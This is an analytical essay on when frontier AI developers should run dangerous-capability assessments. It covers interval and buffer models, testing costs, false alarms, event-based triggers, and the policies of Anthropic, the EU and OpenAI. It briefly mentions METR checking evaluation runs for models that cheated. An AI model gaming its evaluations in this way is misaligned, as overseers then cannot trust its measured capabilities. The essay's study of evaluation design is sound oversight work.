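| Even coverage: crossing never detected | Almost never | Just under 10% |
| Poor coverage above 6: average lag | Just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |
| Poor coverage above 6: crossing never detected | About 10% | About 40% |

The average lag leaves out the crossings that nobody detects, so with the weaker tests it seems to improve when coverage gets worse.

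Bova and colleagues identify two ways testing can fail. Estimates of danger can fall further below the true level as systems become more capable, and this gap can grow quickly once systems pass the levels that the tests cover well. Testers can also discover that a system has crossed a threshold long after it happens, especially if they have concentrated on levels below the threshold and neglected those just above it.

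These gaps matter more when capability jumps. By their formula, the weaker tests would miss a system four units above the threshold about 14% of the time with even coverage, and about 45% of the time with poor coverage above 6. A developer whose tests stop just above the threshold could therefore overlook a very large jump. Running the same tests more often would not help, because in the model a test that misses a level of danger once will miss it again. Only new tests, or a more capable system to which more tests apply, can change the estimate.

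Bova and colleagues mainly recommend dividing a limited testing budget between dangers close to the current level and more severe ones. Developers who test only near the current level rely on past estimates to decide what to build next, so they can fall behind if the danger suddenly grows faster. Those who test only at a distant threshold see no trend towards it and may not prepare. Bova and colleagues also argue against delay, since starting late means building more tests in less time, with less knowledge of how fast the danger is growing. They suggest that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps if past systems turn out to be more dangerous than they first seemed and are approaching a threshold.

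They warn that competition to release models leaves companies less time to build difficult tests. Tests funded early can stay accurate for a while, so the danger seems well understood until systems become too capable for those tests to measure.

A developer can't use the calculation to decide how many tests to run. Its numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say they could not work out detection rates from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. The calculation also uses a single scale of severity, which leaves out dangers that come from combining several abilities. It assumes there are no false alarms, so it ignores one of the main drawbacks of testing more.

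### What more testing costs

Testing takes a lot of skilled people's time. To measure one model's time horizon, METR runs it six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. These should take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks, and several people have to check for runs in which the model cheated, so the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR's capacity is limited, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had not published a time horizon.

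Trials with human participants are far slower. The laboratory work by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, which would fill about two-thirds of a three-month interval before any analysis. It ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. The AI being tested also changed during the trial, because OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and participants got access to both.

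The trial also had too few participants to detect an effect reliably. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but very few in either group did. They calculated that, at the observed completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A useful repeat would need more participants, easier tasks or more time, all of which would make it harder to fit into a short interval. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* involved no laboratory work, but testing one group of just ten people still took two months.

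By the time a slow study appears, developers have already replaced the models it describes. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 empirical studies and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The sample was not random and included research outside safety. At the average pace in the example, capability doubles about 1.7 times in 281 days, which is more than the whole buffer.

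More tests also mean more false alarms. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly raising an alert, and the errors are independent. A developer who tests one capability twice a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Testing three capabilities every three months raises the chance to 46%. Each alarm may delay a release or take staff away from other safety work, as Google's false alarm over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have done. Bova and colleagues also warn that developers under deadline pressure may dismiss a real alert as a false positive. Frequent false alarms would make that easier.

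A larger buffer has a similar drawback. With steady growth alone, an alert set 2.5 doublings below the threshold goes off 20 months before the model crosses it, compared with 12 months for a buffer of 1.5. The developer has to maintain extra precautions for eight more months, and may find them hard to justify for a model still well below the threshold.

Finally, developers have to keep replacing their tests, because running a saturated test more often only adds cost. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described METR's task set as nearly saturated a month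 after it was enlarged.

These costs differ so much between tests that using one interval for all of them makes little sense. A developer can run automated benchmarks during training to notice a jump sooner, and run human trials occasionally to check what the benchmark scores mean. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat an assessment as valid only for a limited time. It also describes putting safeguards in place for the whole range of plausible results while detailed tests are still running. This protects against a jump without faster tests, but the developer may pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

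### The case for a modest buffer

If jumps are small, these precautions don't need to be very demanding. If the average jump in the example is a quarter of a doubling instead of a whole one, the worst-case chance of a missed crossing falls to about 2% with six-monthly tests and 0.2% with three-monthly ones. A buffer of 1.5 doublings would then be enough for most purposes.

Some evidence from broad measures of capability supports this view. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale and finds that the best ones have improved by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024, when the first reasoning models were arriving, would have underestimated later progress only slightly. However, a broad scale can miss a jump in one hazardous skill. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers can't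 yet tell whether new prediction methods will make such jumps easier to forecast.

METR has made a safety argument that assumes smooth growth. In November 2025, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the earlier trend. It then extended that trend using high estimates of the model's current horizon and OpenAI's rate of progress, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had had similar models internally for some time. This gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most reasonable versions of this forecast would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing from automated AI research and from models surviving independently of humans.

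A forecast like this works as a buffer. Twenty hours is about 2.9 doublings above METR's central estimate, nearly twice the buffer in the example. METR could also support the forecast with its findings that AI agents improve "somewhat smoothly" and usually do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. But the forecast assumed no break in the trend, and METR wrote that it could not rule one out, for instance after an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. OpenAI had given METR confidential information about its assumptions, so an outsider could not have made the same argument with as much confidence.

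Progress in the following months was fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a personal forecast with a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of about 15. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was already estimated at about 12 hours. This doesn't contradict METR's bound, which applied only to OpenAI's models. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. The lower end is about the same as METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, and the upper end is far above 20 hours. With that much uncertainty, a tester can't tell whether the model made a large jump or hardly improved, and a buffer of 1.5 doublings would not cover the error in the test.

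## Should a change of training method trigger a new assessment?

Slow human trials and saturated benchmarks limit how often a developer can usefully run a full assessment, so it needs to choose the moments well. An event-triggered assessment is a test that starts because of a named event, not because a fixed interval has run out. Five kinds of event are plausible candidates:

- A new base model, which means that the developer has finished a new pretraining run.
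- A new reinforcement-learning method or source of reward, such as a switch from human ratings to answers that a computer can check.
- A large rise in reinforcement-learning compute, for example tenfold, even if total training compute hardly changes.
- Access to new tools, or a much larger token budget when the model answers.
- An unexpected result on a cheap proxy test, such as an automated benchmark that gives a rough indication of a hazardous skill.

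A developer plans a new base model, training method or tool before it knows what the resulting model can do, so it can prepare safeguards in advance. A surprising benchmark score comes later, but it can reveal a jump whose cause nobody suspected.

### What current rules require

Under section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models. It also covers internal models that could pose much greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than those in earlier reports, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

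Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases, neither of which depends on how it trained the model. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and it then has 30 days to publish.

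These are deadlines for publication, and Anthropic also reports test results in the system cards for new models. The deadlines matter most for models that only staff can use. A Risk Report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that staff start using just after that date could go unreported for about seven months, until the next report. A skill that doubles every four months would grow 3.4-fold in that time. A leap in an internal model's cyber ability would not by itself trigger the 30-day deadline, and GovAI points out that the 2026 rewrite removed the policy's references to cyber operations.

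The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to run light tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points for these tests and justify them in advance. The suggested measures for setting these points, which do not include training method, are time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute at answer time and the tools a model can use.

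Signatories must carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the market, and repeat it if they have reason to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The European Commission lists further post-training, extra tools and more compute at answer time among the changes that could materially alter a model. A company that makes such a change on purpose must finish the new assessment before it releases the changed version. Signatories must also update their reports on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

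Elsewhere, the code requires a signatory to review its whole safety framework if it is about to change how it develops models in a way that could foreseeably make their risks unacceptable. In its reports to the EU's AI Office, the signatory must describe each model's training method, explain how that method differs from those of its other models, and outline the techniques it plans to use over the next six months. The AI Office should therefore hear about a new method, but the method alone doesn't oblige the signatory to run a full assessment sooner.

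OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their tests to releases and to large gains in capability, whatever caused the gain. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 adds that assessment "may" also take place during development. OpenAI combines automated proxy tests with evidence such as expert attacks to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI (2026) still describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The company's 2023 rule, which required tests after every major algorithmic breakthrough, came closer to a trigger based on training methods.

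The Frontier Model Forum gives the most explicit guidance on training methods, but it isn't binding. The Forum describes research and testing teams jointly identifying planned pretraining and post-training runs that could produce a jump. They look for major improvements in architecture or algorithms ("compute multipliers"), new types of input or output, and large compute requirements. Some developers may exempt models below a compute cut-off, unless a model is specialised, for instance one trained mainly on biological sequences. The Forum also advises that a model with a new ability, such as extended reasoning, may need a separate assessment even if it scores lower on older benchmarks.

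### Why Anthropic gave up its compute multiple

Anthropic relaxed its testing rule before it dropped the compute multiple. In October 2024 it extended the limit on improvements after pretraining from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that its latest tests had finished three days late, and that the extra time had improved them. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. According to the policy's changelog, teams on the three-month schedule had to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods.

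Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in the same revision. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, because it had no way to predict confidently how much a model would improve with further scaling. Anthropic considered the danger minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with the fourfold trigger. Neither the announcement of the February 2026 rewrite nor GovAI's analysis mentions the multiple. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) focuses on the thresholds themselves. By then its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available before longer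 studies finished.

The same problem probably made the multiple less useful. Anthropic had used it to decide which models needed a comprehensive assessment, but if every leading model is close enough to a threshold to need one, the multiple no longer helps it choose.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues more broadly that rigid commitments help a company that has predicted the future well, but can otherwise commit it to the wrong actions and encourage staff to follow the letter of a rule instead of its purpose. GovAI largely accepts this argument, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The dispute is mostly about Anthropic's promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, so it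 is little help in judging whether four was a good multiple for scheduling tests.

### Would events be a better guide than intervals?

The argument for event triggers is that jumps may cluster around particular changes, as when reinforcement learning for reasoning brought large gains in mathematics with little extra compute. A developer that knows about such a change can time its tests accordingly.

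How much this helps depends on how many jumps come with a listed event. Suppose a developer can run four full assessments a year. If it spaces them evenly, it discovers a jump a month and a half later on average. If it instead runs two at six-month intervals and reserves two for listed events, following up each event within about two weeks, it discovers jumps that come with an event after about two weeks and other jumps after about three months on average. The second plan is faster overall only if more than about 60% of jumps come with a listed event. Its average delay is one month if 80% do and two months if 40% do.

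Nobody has measured that share. Even for reasoning models, the training method is only a suspected cause of the faster progress.

Event triggers also let a developer prepare for a jump, rather than only detect it afterwards, because the developer knows about a planned change in advance. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a team expecting an unusually capable model can study possible threats beforehand, then recommend stronger safeguards, closer monitoring during training or changes to the training data.

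However, developers may not recognise the important change beforehand. A list of training events would not have included the prompt "Let's think step by step", for example, because it required no training. Developers can reduce this problem by defining events as plain facts, such as whether a computer program now supplies the reward, which are easier to agree on than whether a new method is a "major breakthrough". Cheap proxy tests can catch some changes that a list leaves out, and a few days of internal tests were enough to alert OpenAI to Astra's cyber ability.

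Regulators could also help keep the list up to date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking developments in frontier AI and working out what they meant for the office's work. They recommended setting up a foresight unit to do this.

Training methods also change all the time, and requiring a full assessment after every adjustment would bring back the rushed assessments that Anthropic wanted to avoid. But ignoring small changes is risky too, because they compound. Fifteen improvements that each add 10% to effective compute together raise it more than fourfold, even though none would stand out on its own. A developer could keep a running total and do a full assessment when it reached a set limit, with quicker, simpler tests in between. OpenAI argued in 2025 that more frequent deployments require tests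 that can keep up. The running total is the old effective-compute rule, now used as one trigger among several. It still requires a way to measure gains after pretraining, which Anthropic lacked.

A harder problem is that developers decide for themselves whether an event has occurred. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, because crossing some thresholds would have required a pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. A developer could similarly describe a new training method as a minor adjustment. But an event trigger requires only a test, which is far less disruptive than a pause, so developers should feel less pressure to deny an event.

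Outside checks would also help. Anthropic plans to commission a review about once a year of its compliance with the policy's main procedures, and a dated log of training changes would give the reviewers something to check. Outsiders can verify compute more easily than the novelty of a method, which is one reason *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a first filter for regulators, while calling it an imperfect proxy for risk. Voluntary triggers also don't cover companies that have no policy, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) could not find a public safety framework for some of the AI companies it compared.

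Finally, scale alone can cause a jump, without any change in training method. Including every new base model on the list covers many such cases, but the assessment comes late if the model acquires a skill partway through training. For capabilities that are dangerous inside the laboratory, developers would also need to run quick tests at set amounts of compute during training. They could also check for any known precursors.

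### A mixed rule applied to two past models

Combining triggers could address these weaknesses. For example, a developer might have to run a full assessment as soon as a listed event occurs, six months have passed since the last one, or a proxy score exceeds its forecast by a set margin.

The margin determines how often the proxy raises a false alarm. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for general benchmarks had a typical error of 9.5 points. If errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, a score will exceed its forecast by more than 19 points about 2.3% of the time by chance. With a 19-point margin, a developer who runs 20 benchmarks on ten versions of its models each year would get four or five false alarms a year. A margin of 28.5 points would reduce that to about one every four years but miss more real jumps.

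The table shows how the three triggers would have worked for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Trigger | o1, released September 2024 | Mythos Preview, announced April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed event | New training method, known before the run | Clear only if it had a new base model |
| Six-month limit | Early 2025, after release | August 2026, after the announcement |
| Proxy alarm | Probably during training, in maths and some sciences | Probably during training, before wide internal use |

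#### The arrival of o1

For o1, the new training method would have triggered the rule before OpenAI had any scores to compare. The company could then have scheduled tests during the training run and a full assessment at the end.

Whether the proxy raised an alarm would have depended on the subject. Suppose OpenAI had forecast the same scores as GPT-4o's, since training compute had hardly risen. The actual scores would have beaten that forecast by 65 points in competition maths and, on expert-level questions, by 33 in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 7 in biology. If the alarm threshold were 19 points above the forecast, maths, physics and chemistry would each have raised an alarm, but a developer who monitored only biology would have seen nothing unusual. An alarm in one subject should therefore lead to tests in every hazardous field.

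The mixed rule would have brought o1's assessment forward but might not have changed the result, because OpenAI's own tests before release found no dramatic danger in the model. The rule would also have required a new assessment for o3, because OpenAI had increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold.

#### The arrival of Mythos Preview

The mixed rule is harder to apply to Mythos Preview, because outsiders don't know what produced its gains. If it was a new, larger base model, as one commentator inferred, the rule would have required a full assessment as soon as pretraining and any further training were complete. If the gains came from many small improvements to an existing base model, there might have been no single event to trigger the rule.

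The proxy alarm would probably have worked in either case, because the early results that led Anthropic to hold its 24-hour review came during training. Under the mixed rule, those results would also have triggered a full assessment of the model's cyber ability. Staff had an early version of the model on 24 February, the day Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect without the fourfold trigger. If Anthropic had assessed the model promptly and published the result, outsiders could have had some notice in the six weeks before the announcement.

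A single assessment in February would still have understated the danger, because the version that partners received in April was much stronger. The developer would have to repeat the proxy tests on each major version and run another full assessment if the scores rose sharply again.

Anthropic would also have needed a cyber threshold to decide how it had to respond to the results. Its July 2026 policy would not clearly have required an early analysis either. The rule for internal models covers misalignment and automated research, and the rule for public releases might not apply to a model that only selected partners can use.
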